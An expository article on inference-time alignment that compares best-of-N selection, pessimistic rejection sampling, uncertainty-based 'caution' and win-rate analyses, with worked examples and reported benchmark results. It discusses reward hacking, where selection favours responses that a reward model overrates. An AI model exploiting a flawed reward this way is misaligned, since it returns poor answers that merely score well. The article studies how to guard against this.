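# Inference-Time Alignment When a Prompt Has Several Acceptable Responses

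## Choosing one good answer among many at generation time

Inference-time alignment methods improve a language model's responses by using extra computation when a prompt arrives, without changing the model. A language model responds to an input text (the prompt) by generating one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can get a different response on every run. The better-known way to align a model is to change its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers fit a scoring function to people's judgements of responses, then adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

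Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, sort inference-time alignment methods by the size of the unit they work on: some sample several complete responses and pick one, some adjust the choice of every token, and some work a segment at a time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a typical token-level rule, which adds a weighted reward for the text so far to the log-probability of each possible next token. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) surveys other methods, which alter the network's internal activations while it computes.

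Picking among complete responses needs the least access to the model, since it only requires drawing samples. However, Lin and Zhang point out that if the model hardly ever produces a good response, no amount of searching through its samples will find one.

### Prompts, responses and rewards

Here, x denotes a prompt and y a response. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed language model, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A selection method draws N responses to the same prompt independently from π_ref and must return one response from this candidate pool.

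The true reward r(x, y) measures how good response y is for prompt x. It can represent agreement with human preferences, or whether the response passes a proof checker or a set of software tests. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the system's designer does not know the true reward. In the binary case, r is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. A prompt's acceptable set contains all the responses with reward 1, and any one of them is enough.

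A prompt often has an enormous number of acceptable responses. A request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes can be answered with Euclid's argument or with Euler's, which uses the sum of the reciprocals of the primes, and each can be worded in countless ways. A request for a function that sorts a list can be met with merge sort, quicksort or a library call. A question about how to prepare for a job interview has many sensible answers and many bad ones. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, use the example of a mathematics olympiad, where one complete solution earns the marks and the set of complete solutions includes every variation in approach, word choice and punctuation. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, also treat correctness in dialogue and open-ended questions as membership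 in a set of valid responses.

Joshi and colleagues treat a whole response, which may run to thousands of tokens, as a single action rather than modeling each token as a separate decision. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which a context arrives, the learner takes one action, and that action has a reward. Little is lost, because each new state is just the old text plus the new token, and the reward typically comes only at the end. The simplification does hide partial progress, since under a binary reward a proof with one wrong line counts the same as gibberish.

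### The base case: an exact checker

If a checker computes r without error, selection is trivial because we can run the checker on every candidate and return any that passes. This fails only if the pool contains no acceptable response.

Let γ be the chance that one sample is acceptable. One sample fails with probability 1 − γ, and since the samples are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − γ)^N. The pool therefore contains an acceptable response with probability

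1 − (1 − γ)^N.

To find how large N must be for a permitted error ε, use the fact that 1 − γ is never more than e^(−γ). The chance of failure is then at most e^(−γN), which falls to ε or below once

N ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε).

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses this bound to set the size of the pool. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 5 × ln 20 ≈ 14.98, so 15 samples are enough. The exact formula gives 14, since 0.8^13 is about 0.055 and 0.8^14 is about 0.044. Cutting the error fifty-fold, to 0.001, raises the bound only from 15 samples to 35. A weaker model raises it much more. If γ drops from 0.2 to 0.02, with ε still at 0.05, the bound rises tenfold, to 150.

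The γ in this calculation is specific to a single prompt, and an average over prompts cannot replace it. Suppose a model solves half of all problems with probability 40% per sample and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 20%, and 14 samples per problem solve about half the problems, but the formula with γ = 0.2 predicts 96%. Real models behave somewhat like this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

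When problems differ in difficulty, using their average γ can underestimate the chance of failure but never overestimate it, because that chance, (1 − γ)^N, is a convex function of γ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that the textbook curve is an upper bound on real performance and should not be used as a forecast. For the same reason, Hanneke, Wang and Xu require the chance of an acceptable sample to be at least γ for almost every prompt, which is a strong condition for a model that cannot solve a block of problems.

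Exact checkers are also uncommon. Bay and Yearick name the few domains that have something close: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant, and numerical answers with a key. Even a test suite is finite, so a wrong program can pass it. A checker's small error rates matter a great deal when most candidates are unacceptable. If γ is still 0.2 and a checker passes 90% of acceptable candidates and 10% of unacceptable ones, then out of 100 candidates, 18 of the 20 acceptable ones pass, and so do 8 of the 80 unacceptable ones. A system that returns a random passing candidate is then right at most 18 times in 26, or 69%, however many samples it draws. By Iyengar's formula for this rule, it already reaches 68% with 14 samples.

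### What a method may have in place of the checker

Theories of selection differ mainly in what they put where the exact check was.

The mildest change is to replace the true reward with an imperfect score. A reward model, usually a second network fitted to human judgements, gives each candidate a score that estimates its true reward. The standard method, best-of-N, returns the highest-scoring candidate. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the method chooses responses that score well but are poor. Huang and colleagues give a method access to each sampled response's score and the probability the reference policy assigned to that response. They take the reward model as given, with a stated average error, and don't analyze how it was made.

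In Hanneke, Wang and Xu's setting, the learner gets m training prompts, each with a pool of candidates drawn from the reference policy and labelled as acceptable or not. At test time, it gets a new prompt and an unlabelled pool. A weaker form of feedback reveals only whether one proposed answer is correct, as when a checker verifies a submitted proof. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this weaker feedback and a richer form that reveals the entire acceptable set for each training prompt.

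Training data often contain only correct examples. A mathematician's proof or a programmer's code gives one correct answer but no information about which other answers would also be correct. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses such examples, called demonstrations.

Without any information about the reward, a method can still count how often each answer appears among the candidates and return the most common one. This works when the answer the model gives most often is a good one.

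These kinds of access cannot be strictly ranked. A bad reward model can be less useful than a few good demonstrations. The signals also come at different times. A checker or a reward model evaluates the current candidates, while labels and demonstrations concern earlier prompts and help only if something carries over to the new one.

### Neighbouring problems

In ordinary classification, each input has one correct label. Treating the whole set of acceptable responses as the label puts the present problem in this form, but can make it much harder. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues show this with an example in which there are infinitely many inputs, and the acceptable set for each is either {1, 2} or {1, 3}, with no pattern to which. No finite amount of training data reveals the acceptable set of a new input, but a system that always answers 1 is always right and needs no training.

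List learning relaxes classification by letting the learner return several labels, and the learner succeeds if the one correct label is among them. *A Characterization of List Learnability* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2022) describes uses such as a shortlist of possible illnesses for a doctor to consider. With a list of length one, the problem is ordinary classification. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues call list learning the dual of their own problem, in which the target supplies several labels and the learner only one. A candidate pool resembles a list in that it probably contains a good response, but selection also requires identifying which candidate that is.

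Joshi and colleagues argue that a system need not learn to answer the way good answerers do, with the same mixture of approaches in the same proportions, and that learning to do so can be impossible even when the real task is easy. In their example, there are infinitely many questions and the reward accepts every answer to each one, so a system can earn full reward without any training examples. Copying a particular expert, however, would require knowing which answers that expert favours on questions nobody has asked yet. No number of examples is enough to learn this, because the reward allows the expert to favour any answer on the remaining questions.

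### Measuring what a learner needs

The amount of data a method needs to learn about the reward depends on the reward class, the known set of functions that the learner treats as candidates for the true reward. If this set included every possible function, the learner could not use examples to infer anything about the reward on new prompts.

Here is a toy class. Suppose that readers accept a summary exactly when it is no longer than some limit, and the learner does not know the limit. The reward class has one function for each possible limit. The learner sees m summaries, drawn at random, with a mark on each, and sets its own limit at the length of the longest accepted one. It can then err only by rejecting summaries that fall between its limit and the true one. Picture the band of lengths just below the true limit that holds a share ε of all summaries. The learner's error can exceed ε only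 if no training example landed in that band, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and so at most e^(−εm). To push this below δ, take

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

The sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning with this goal is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Here δ is the tolerated chance of an unrepresentative training set, and ε is the tolerated error rate on new cases when the training set is representative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 examples suffice. The algebra is the same as for the exact checker, with training examples in place of candidates.

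The example is realizable, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class. If readers also cared about tone, no length limit would reproduce their judgements, and the best one might still be wrong on 10% of summaries. Agnostic learning does not assume that the true reward is in the class. The learner only has to come within ε of the best function there, which here means erring on at most 10% plus ε of summaries. This usually requires more data. In Charikar and Pabbaraju's bounds for list learning, the error shrinks roughly as 1/m in the realizable case, while the excess error over the best function shrinks roughly as 1/√m in the agnostic case. Halving ε therefore takes roughly twice as much data in the realizable case and four times as much in the agnostic case.

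Many useful classes are infinite, such as the class of length limits when length can take any value, so counting functions does not measure their difficulty. The classical measure for yes-or-no judgements is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of prompt–response pairs if, for every way of marking those pairs good or bad, some function in the class produces those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Length limits shatter any single summary but no set of two, because no limit accepts a 200-word summary and rejects a 100-word one, so their VC dimension is 1. Adding a minimum length raises it to 2, and in general unions of up to r intervals on a line have VC dimension 2r.

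On a shattered set, a learner cannot infer anything about the marks on some pairs from the marks on the others. If a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, any finite training set can therefore leave most of the relevant marks undetermined. By a basic theorem of learning theory, a class of yes-or-no functions is learnable from finitely many examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

Selecting a good response does not require finite VC dimension. Hanneke, Wang and Xu give a class with infinitely many prompts and two possible responses, A and B. Response A is acceptable on every prompt, and B is acceptable on an arbitrary subset of them. The class shatters the pairs formed by B with any number of prompts, so its VC dimension is infinite, and no finite number of examples is enough to learn where B is acceptable. Selecting well still takes no training data. The selector draws (1/γ)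 ln(1/ε) candidates and returns A if it appears. Otherwise every candidate is B, and B is acceptable unless the pool contains no acceptable response, which is rare. With γ = 0.2, fifteen samples keep the error below 5%. The VC dimension measures how hard it is to judge every response, which selection does not require. Hanneke, Wang and Xu replace it with the alignment dimension, which depends only on pairs where one response is good and the other bad.

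## Selecting with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-N works with any reward model, since it only requires a score for each candidate. But as N grows, the pool is more likely to contain a bad response with a very high score.

Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are acceptable, and that the reward model gives them 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 79% are plainly wrong and score 0. The remaining 1% are decoys: they are wrong too, but the reward model misses the error and gives them a 1. Best-of-N returns a decoy whenever the pool contains one, so it succeeds only if the pool has no decoys and at least one acceptable response. The pool has no decoys with probability 0.99^N, and it consists entirely of plainly wrong responses with probability 0.79^N. Best-of-N therefore succeeds with probability

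0.99^N − 0.79^N.

| N | 1 | 5 | 14 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 64% | 83% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |

The best choice is N = 14. At N = 100 the pool contains about 20 acceptable responses, but best-of-N returns one of them only 37% of the time, because the pool usually also contains a decoy.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this rise and fall in a real system. They drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. For one GSM8K question, the top-scoring response out of 1,000 was a long step-by-step solution with the wrong answer.

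### Reward-model error and coverage

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection method can do despite errors like these. A method can use only the sampled responses and their scores and probabilities, a setting they call sample-and-evaluate access. They measure a method's efficiency by the number of responses it draws.

They measure the quality of a reward model r̂ by its mean squared error on the reference policy's own responses:

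ε_RM² = the average of (r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))² over responses y from π_ref.

Developers often train reward models on responses of this kind, so it is reasonable to assume this average is small. Even then, the reward model can make large errors on rare responses. In the example, ε_RM² is 0.2 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 1², or about 0.01, so ε_RM is about 0.1. Nearly all of ε_RM² comes from the decoys.

How much such errors matter depends on how far a method moves away from the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of a policy π measures this distance:

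C(π) = the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses y from π.

The coverage coefficient equals 1 if π is the reference policy, and it grows as π puts more weight on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. For example, if π always returns one particular response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, the coefficient is 1,000.

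The uniform coverage coefficient, C_∞(π), is the largest value of the same ratio instead of its average. It can be much larger than the average. Suppose π puts 99% of its probability on responses that the reference policy gives as often as π does, and 1% on responses that the reference policy gives a thousand times less often than π does. The average ratio is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11, but the largest is 1,000.

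Coverage and reward-model error combine in a single inequality, which most of the theory rests on. To find the reward model's average error on responses from π, we can average over responses from π_ref instead, weighting each error by the ratio π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this weighted average is at most the root mean square of the ratio times the root mean square of the error. The mean square of the ratio under π_ref is exactly C(π), so

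average error on responses from π ≤ √C(π) × ε_RM.

If π has a coefficient of 25, its responses can have an average error up to five times ε_RM.

### A limit on every method

Regret at inference time is the comparator policy's expected true reward minus the method's. From here on, C without an argument is the coverage coefficient of the comparator policy, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret much below √C × ε_RM. Take any selection method and any C of at least 16, up to the largest coefficient that a policy can have on the prompt. There is then a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most ε_RM², and a comparator policy with coefficient at most C, for which the method's regret is at least

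¼ × √C × ε_RM.

With C = 100 and ε_RM = 0.1, this is 0.25. Drawing more samples does not help, since the bound holds for every N.

In the proof, the reward model scores every response 0, so its scores carry no information. If the distribution of the method's responses is far from the reference policy, the proof uses the reference policy as the comparator and sets the true reward low on the responses the method favours. If the distribution is close to the reference policy, the proof uses a comparator further from the reference policy and sets the true reward high on the responses that comparator favours. In both cases, the reward model's errors fall mostly on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, so the mean squared error stays within ε_RM².

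### The two terms in the best-of-N bound

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε_RM) / N + √N × ε_RM,

provided that N is at least a constant times C × ln(1/ε_RM).

The first term, which falls as N grows, reflects the risk that the pool lacks responses as good as the comparator policy's. To bound this risk, the proof compares Best-of-N with a hypothetical method that imitates the comparator by rejection sampling from the same pool. This method goes through the candidates and accepts each one with a probability proportional to the ratio of its probability under the comparator to its probability under the reference policy. With enough candidates, the accepted response has nearly the comparator's distribution. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate in the pool, so its choice scores at least as high as the accepted response.

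The second term reflects reward hacking and grows with N. A high score is only as reliable as the reward model is on the chosen response. Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears in the pool, which happens with probability at most N times its probability under the reference policy. The ratio of a response's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the reference policy is therefore at most N, and so is the coverage coefficient of best-of-N. By the inequality above, the reward model's average error on the responses best-of-N selects is at most √N × ε_RM.

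Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms balance when N is about (C/ε_RM)^(2/3), and regret is then about (C × ε_RM²)^(1/3). For a fixed C, this regret shrinks in proportion to ε_RM^(2/3), while the limit on every method shrinks in proportion to ε_RM. If C is close to 1 and ε_RM is 0.001, the best-of-N guarantee is about 0.01 and the limit is about 0.001.

A better proof cannot close this gap, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with moderate C on which best-of-N has regret of order ε_RM^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. If N is below about ε_RM^(−2/3), the pool is likely to miss rare responses that the comparator policy relies on, and no selection rule can make up for that. If N is larger, √N × ε_RM is at least ε_RM^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues choose the rewards so that best-of-N has regret that large.

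In their construction, each response in an infinite list is a quarter as likely as the previous one under the reference policy and half as likely under the comparator. The ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference policy's therefore doubles at each step. If the ratio stops growing after twenty responses, the average coefficient is below 8, but the uniform coefficient is above a million. The comparator gets much of its value from responses that are rare under the reference policy. Best-of-N needs a large pool to find them, but a larger pool also contains more responses whose scores are badly wrong.

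The problem in this proof changes with N, so the result shows that a designer who knows only C and ε_RM cannot pick an N that does well on every problem with those values. It does not show that best-of-N does badly at every N on one fixed problem. The result also depends on measuring performance by expected reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by using win rate instead.

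### Why binary rewards are easier

Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the uniform coefficient is small. Its regret is then at most a constant times

e^(−N/C_∞) + √N × ε_RM,

for N of at least C_∞. The first term now falls exponentially. When the ratio between the policies never exceeds C_∞, the imaginary rejection sampler can reproduce the comparator exactly, and it fails only if it accepts none of the N candidates. With N of about C_∞ × ln(1/ε_RM), regret is of order √(C_∞ × ln(1/ε_RM)) × ε_RM. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the limit on every method whenever C_∞ is close to C.

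With binary rewards, the two coefficients can be equal. Let the comparator be the reference policy restricted to the acceptable set, so that it behaves like someone who keeps sampling until an acceptable response appears. A share γ of the reference policy's responses are acceptable, so the comparator gives each of these with 1/γ times its original probability. The ratio is 1/γ for every response it can return, which makes the average and the maximum the same:

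C = C_∞ = 1/γ.

The comparator always earns a reward of 1, so regret is simply the chance of returning an unacceptable response. The bound becomes a constant times

e^(−γN) + √N × ε_RM.

The first term is the failure bound for an exact checker, and the second is the amount added to the bound by using a reward model instead. In the example, γ is 0.2 and ε_RM is about 0.1, so the recommended N is 5 × ln 10, or about 12. Best-of-N then succeeds 83% of the time, almost exactly its peak success rate.

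Having many acceptable responses helps by lowering C. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the reference policy gives each one 0.02% of the time. Together they make up 20% of its responses, so C is 5. If the task were to match a policy that always returns one particular response from this set, C would be 5,000. The restricted reference policy has the smallest C of any policy that always answers acceptably, again by Cauchy–Schwarz.

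Well-tuned best-of-N is therefore near-optimal for binary rewards, but only in how its worst-case regret scales with γ and ε_RM. Another method can still do much better on a particular prompt. In the example, best-of-N fails at least 17% of the time for any N, while a different rule can reduce the failure rate to about 5%.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose such a rule, called inference-time pessimism. In offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn from a fixed dataset, pessimism means judging each option by a cautious estimate of its value, so a high score counts for less if it could easily be wrong.

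Let S(π) be the average score of responses from a policy π, and J(π) their average true reward. The error inequality gives

J(π) ≥ S(π) − √C(π) × ε_RM.

The geometric mean of two positive numbers is never more than their arithmetic mean. Applying this to β × C(π) and ε_RM²/β, for any positive β, gives

J(π) ≥ S(π) − (β/2) × C(π) − ε_RM²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best guaranteed reward maximizes S(π) − (β/2) × C(π), its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Up to a constant, this penalty is β times the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A larger β keeps the chosen policy closer to the reference policy.

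The best policy under this penalty has a simple form. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by

max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ) / β,

where the normalizing constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response that scores below λ gets no weight, and above λ the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score.

The method estimates λ from the pool of N candidates, because computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response. The estimate is the value of λ that makes the average multiplier over the candidates equal 1. Raising λ lowers every positive multiplier, so only one value satisfies this condition, and the method can find it by sorting the scores and working through them once.

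It then chooses a response by rejection sampling. It takes candidates one at a time and accepts each with probability

max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ) / (1 − λ),

returning the first one that it accepts. If it accepts none of the N candidates, it draws one more response and returns that. The theoretical version draws a new pool for this step, while the experiments reuse the pool from which they estimated λ.

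In the example, setting β = 0.1 gives a λ of about 0.51. The method then never accepts a plainly wrong response, accepts an acceptable one 98% of the time, and always accepts a decoy. In effect, it returns the first candidate that is not plainly wrong. Such candidates make up 21% of the total, and acceptable responses make up 20%, so the success rate approaches 0.20/0.21, or about 95%.

A larger pool does not reduce the risk of selecting a decoy. In best-of-N, a single decoy in the pool beats every acceptable response. The pessimistic rule stops at the first candidate it accepts, so later decoys make no difference. Extra samples improve the estimate of λ and make the rule less likely to reject every candidate. If we treat λ as known, the rule's success rate is 92% at N = 14 and 95% at N = 100.

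The choice of β does matter. With a known λ and unlimited samples, the rule's success rates in this example are:

| β | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0% | 86% | 94% | 95% | 36% | 22% |

When β is tiny, the rule returns only the highest-scoring responses, which are the decoys. When β is huge, it barely changes the reference policy, which succeeds 20% of the time.

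### What pessimism guarantees and costs

The guarantee follows from the same inequalities. The pessimistic policy maximizes the penalized score, so its penalized score is at least as high as the comparator policy's. The comparator's average score is in turn at most √C × ε_RM below its true reward. Putting these together, regret is at most

√C × ε_RM + (β/2) × C + ε_RM²/(2β).

Setting β = ε_RM/√C makes this 2 × √C × ε_RM, which matches the limit on every method up to a constant factor. In the example, β is about 0.045 and the success rate is again 95%. Estimating λ and using a finite pool add further error, but Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee keeps the same form once N is at least about 1/β times a logarithmic factor.

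For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes, because the policy the method tries to sample from does not depend on N. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. Accuracy can still fall slightly as N grows, because a small pool may happen to do better than the guarantee and a larger one may lose some of that advantage, but the result never drops below the guaranteed level.

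The better guarantee requires more samples. With the recommended β, the method needs about √C/ε_RM samples, ignoring logarithms. If C is close to 1 and ε_RM is 0.001, this is about 1,000 samples, while best-of-N reaches its weaker guarantee with about 100. Huang and colleagues show that some increase in samples is unavoidable, because for any N up to about 1/ε_RM, there is a problem on which every method has regret of order 1/N, ignoring logarithms.

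The straight-line weighting also matters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalizes a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which makes the weights grow exponentially with the score. Huang and colleagues point out that exponential weights can miss the optimal guarantee at every β, because they can put too much weight on a few high scores. Rejection sampling with exponential weights can also take around e^(1/β) draws, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, compared with a small multiple of 10 for the straight-line weights.

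In practice, a designer rarely knows C or ε_RM and so must tune β. This is easier than tuning N for best-of-N, where N determines both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. With pessimism, the designer can make N as large as the budget allows and tune only β. This assumes that the reward model is given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu show that a pessimistic rule can fail when the system must learn the reward from labelled examples.

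### Experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, multiple-choice college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 problems from the harder MATH benchmark. They used several small open models as reference policies and four open reward models, the smallest of which was OASST. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses, drew pools from them 50 times, and averaged the results. They counted a response as correct if its final answer was right.

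With OASST as the reward model on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of pessimism with a tuned β kept rising. A second comparison gave both methods 8,192 responses per prompt and used the best β for pessimism. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single response from the reference policy, for OASST and for ArmoRM, the largest of the reward models.

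| Reference policy | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, best-of-N made all four models do worse than answering once, and pessimism prevented this. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did better on all four, by a wide margin for Mistral-7B. Across all 44 combinations of task, reference policy and reward model, pessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-N in 15, and one was a tie. Pessimism was never behind with OASST, but it was behind in 7 of 11 cases with ArmoRM. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

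The distribution of scores helps explain why best-of-N did so well with ArmoRM. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and incorrect responses to one GSM8K prompt separately. Under ArmoRM, the highest score for an incorrect response was below the highest for a correct one, so best-of-N would always be right on this prompt given enough samples. Pessimism had no top-scoring incorrect responses to guard against, so it only caused the most reliable candidates to be passed over.

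The comparison also favours pessimism because the authors tuned β but kept best-of-N at 8,192 samples, where reward hacking is worst. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as pessimism. This fits the theory, since a final answer is either right or wrong, and tuned best-of-N is near-optimal for binary rewards. The experiments therefore support pessimism mainly as protection against choosing N badly.

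The authors expect a larger difference under finer evaluation, such as checking the proof as well as the final answer. However, passing or failing each proof is still a binary reward. It would reduce γ but leave the two coverage coefficients equal for the restricted reference policy. A clear advantage for pessimism seems more likely with graded rewards, where the best responses are very rare and a good comparator policy spreads its weight over several levels of quality.

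A small test on open-ended requests used 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-4o-mini compared the selected responses with ones from the reference policy. With only five pools per prompt, the results were too noisy to distinguish the two methods.

### Using more information about the errors

The pessimistic rule penalizes moving away from the reference policy in the same way whether or not the reward model is wrong about the responses. Yu and colleagues argue that the rule is therefore too conservative, because some unusual responses really are better. Their alternative, called caution, estimates the uncertainty of each score separately.

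Caution trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the reference policy. The network's predictions tend to be poor on unusual responses. Caution subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. The training needs prompts and sampled responses but no labels.

On GSM8K, accuracy with caution peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512, while ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%. Caution therefore beat best-of-N even when each used its best N, which Huang and colleagues mostly did not achieve. It also moved the wrong answer that had ranked first out of 1,000 down to 996th.

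Caution did less well when the questions were unlike those used to train the predictor. On BigBench-Hard, with the predictor still trained on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 18.5% and fell to 11.0% at N = 512. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the candidate with the smallest prediction error did better, peaking at 22.9% and ending at 22.1% at N = 512. This method also did better on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. When a reward model is this unreliable, how typical a response looks can be a better guide than its score.

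Caution uses the reward model's internal features, so the limit on methods with only sample-and-evaluate access does not apply to it. In the 20/79/1 example, it could do better than 95% if the decoys looked unusual to the predictor, but it could not pick them out if they looked like ordinary responses. Yu and colleagues' proof that caution improves on best-of-N covers only a simplified setting, where the true reward is a linear function of the response's features and several other conditions hold.

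*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) relies on the reward model's scores but adjusts how cautiously it uses them for each prompt, based on how many responses score close to the maximum. In their model, the share of responses within u of the top score of 1 is about u^(1/κ), where κ describes the tail of the distribution. With κ = 0.25, only one response in 10,000 scores above 0.9, and with κ = 4 more than half do. Their regret analysis favours best-of-N-style selection when high scores are rare, since a cautious rule would seldom return one of the high-scoring responses. When high scores are common, it favours pessimism, because picking the very highest scores gains little and exposes the method to the reward model's errors.

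Hsu and colleagues' method estimates κ from the scores in each pool and sets its penalty accordingly, using a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. They report improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, for a range of reference policies and reward models. But the estimate of κ uses only the scores, so it cannot be used to tell whether the highest-scoring responses deserve their scores.

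## Judging best-of-N by win rate

Huang and colleagues judged selection methods by expected true reward and reward models by mean squared error. On those measures, best-of-N falls short of the best possible guarantee. In the purely theoretical paper *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block change both measures and find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper with Huang.

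### Why the order of scores matters more than their size

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the reward model in the 20/79/1 example scored acceptable responses 0.5 instead of 0.99. Best-of-N would still return the same response from each pool as before, but ε_RM² would rise from about 0.01 to 0.06. This makes ε_RM² a measure of reward-model quality that is a poor guide to how best-of-N behaves.

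Sriraman and Block also object that nobody observes numerical rewards for open-ended requests. Developers usually show people two responses, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to their choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The number of comparisons needed to recover accurate rewards this way can grow exponentially with the largest reward. Sriraman and Block doubt that open-ended requests have a true numerical reward beyond a ranking of responses.

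They therefore measure a policy π by its win rate against the reference policy:

W(π) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, y′)) + ½ × P(r(x, y) = r(x, y′)),

where y comes from π and y′ from π_ref. The reference policy has a win rate of ½ against itself. A policy's win rate is also the average percentile of its responses among the reference policy's responses. A response that beats 99% of them contributes 0.99, whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

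The matching measure of reward-model quality is the pairwise error, ε_pw. For two responses drawn independently from the reference policy, the error is 1 if the reward model and the true reward rank them in opposite orders, ½ if exactly one of the two rewards ties them, and 0 otherwise. ε_pw is the average of this error over such pairs.

In the 20/79/1 example, only pairs with exactly one decoy cause errors. A pair contains an acceptable response and a decoy with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.004, and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. A pair contains a plainly wrong response and a decoy with probability 2 × 0.79 × 0.01 = 0.0158. These two responses are equally bad, but the reward model scores the decoy higher, which counts as an error of ½. So ε_pw is 0.004 + ½ × 0.0158, or about 0.012.

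Either error measure can be small while the other is large. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves ε_pw unchanged but can make the squared error very large. Conversely, if most responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can scramble their order, making ε_pw large while the squared error remains negligible.

### Bounds for tuned best-of-N

The new analysis also needs a new measure of coverage. For a cap M, the E_M-divergence of a policy is

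E_M(π) = the average of max(0, π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) − M) over responses y from π_ref.

This is the amount of probability that π places above M times the reference policy's probability. It is also the smallest possible distance, in total variation, between π and a policy that respects the cap. (The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses.)

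Rare responses have little effect on this measure. The policy in the earlier example has a uniform coverage coefficient of 1,000, but it exceeds the reference policy's probabilities on only 1% of its responses, so its E_M is below 0.01 for every M of at least 1.

From here on, E_M without an argument refers to the comparator policy, and regret means the comparator's win rate minus the method's. Sriraman and Block show that, for any cap M, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

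(M + N) × ε_pw + E_M + e^(−N/M).

The proof follows the rejection-sampling argument for expected reward, but first replaces the comparator with the closest policy that respects the cap, which adds at most E_M to the loss. Rejection sampling then fails to imitate that policy with probability at most about e^(−N/M). Misordered scores add at most M × ε_pw for the capped policy and N × ε_pw for best-of-N, because M and N bound the two policies' ratios to the reference policy.

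Setting M = N / ln(1/ε_pw) reduces the last term to ε_pw. Regret is then of order N × ε_pw + E_M, although the theorem as stated has an extra logarithm in the first term.

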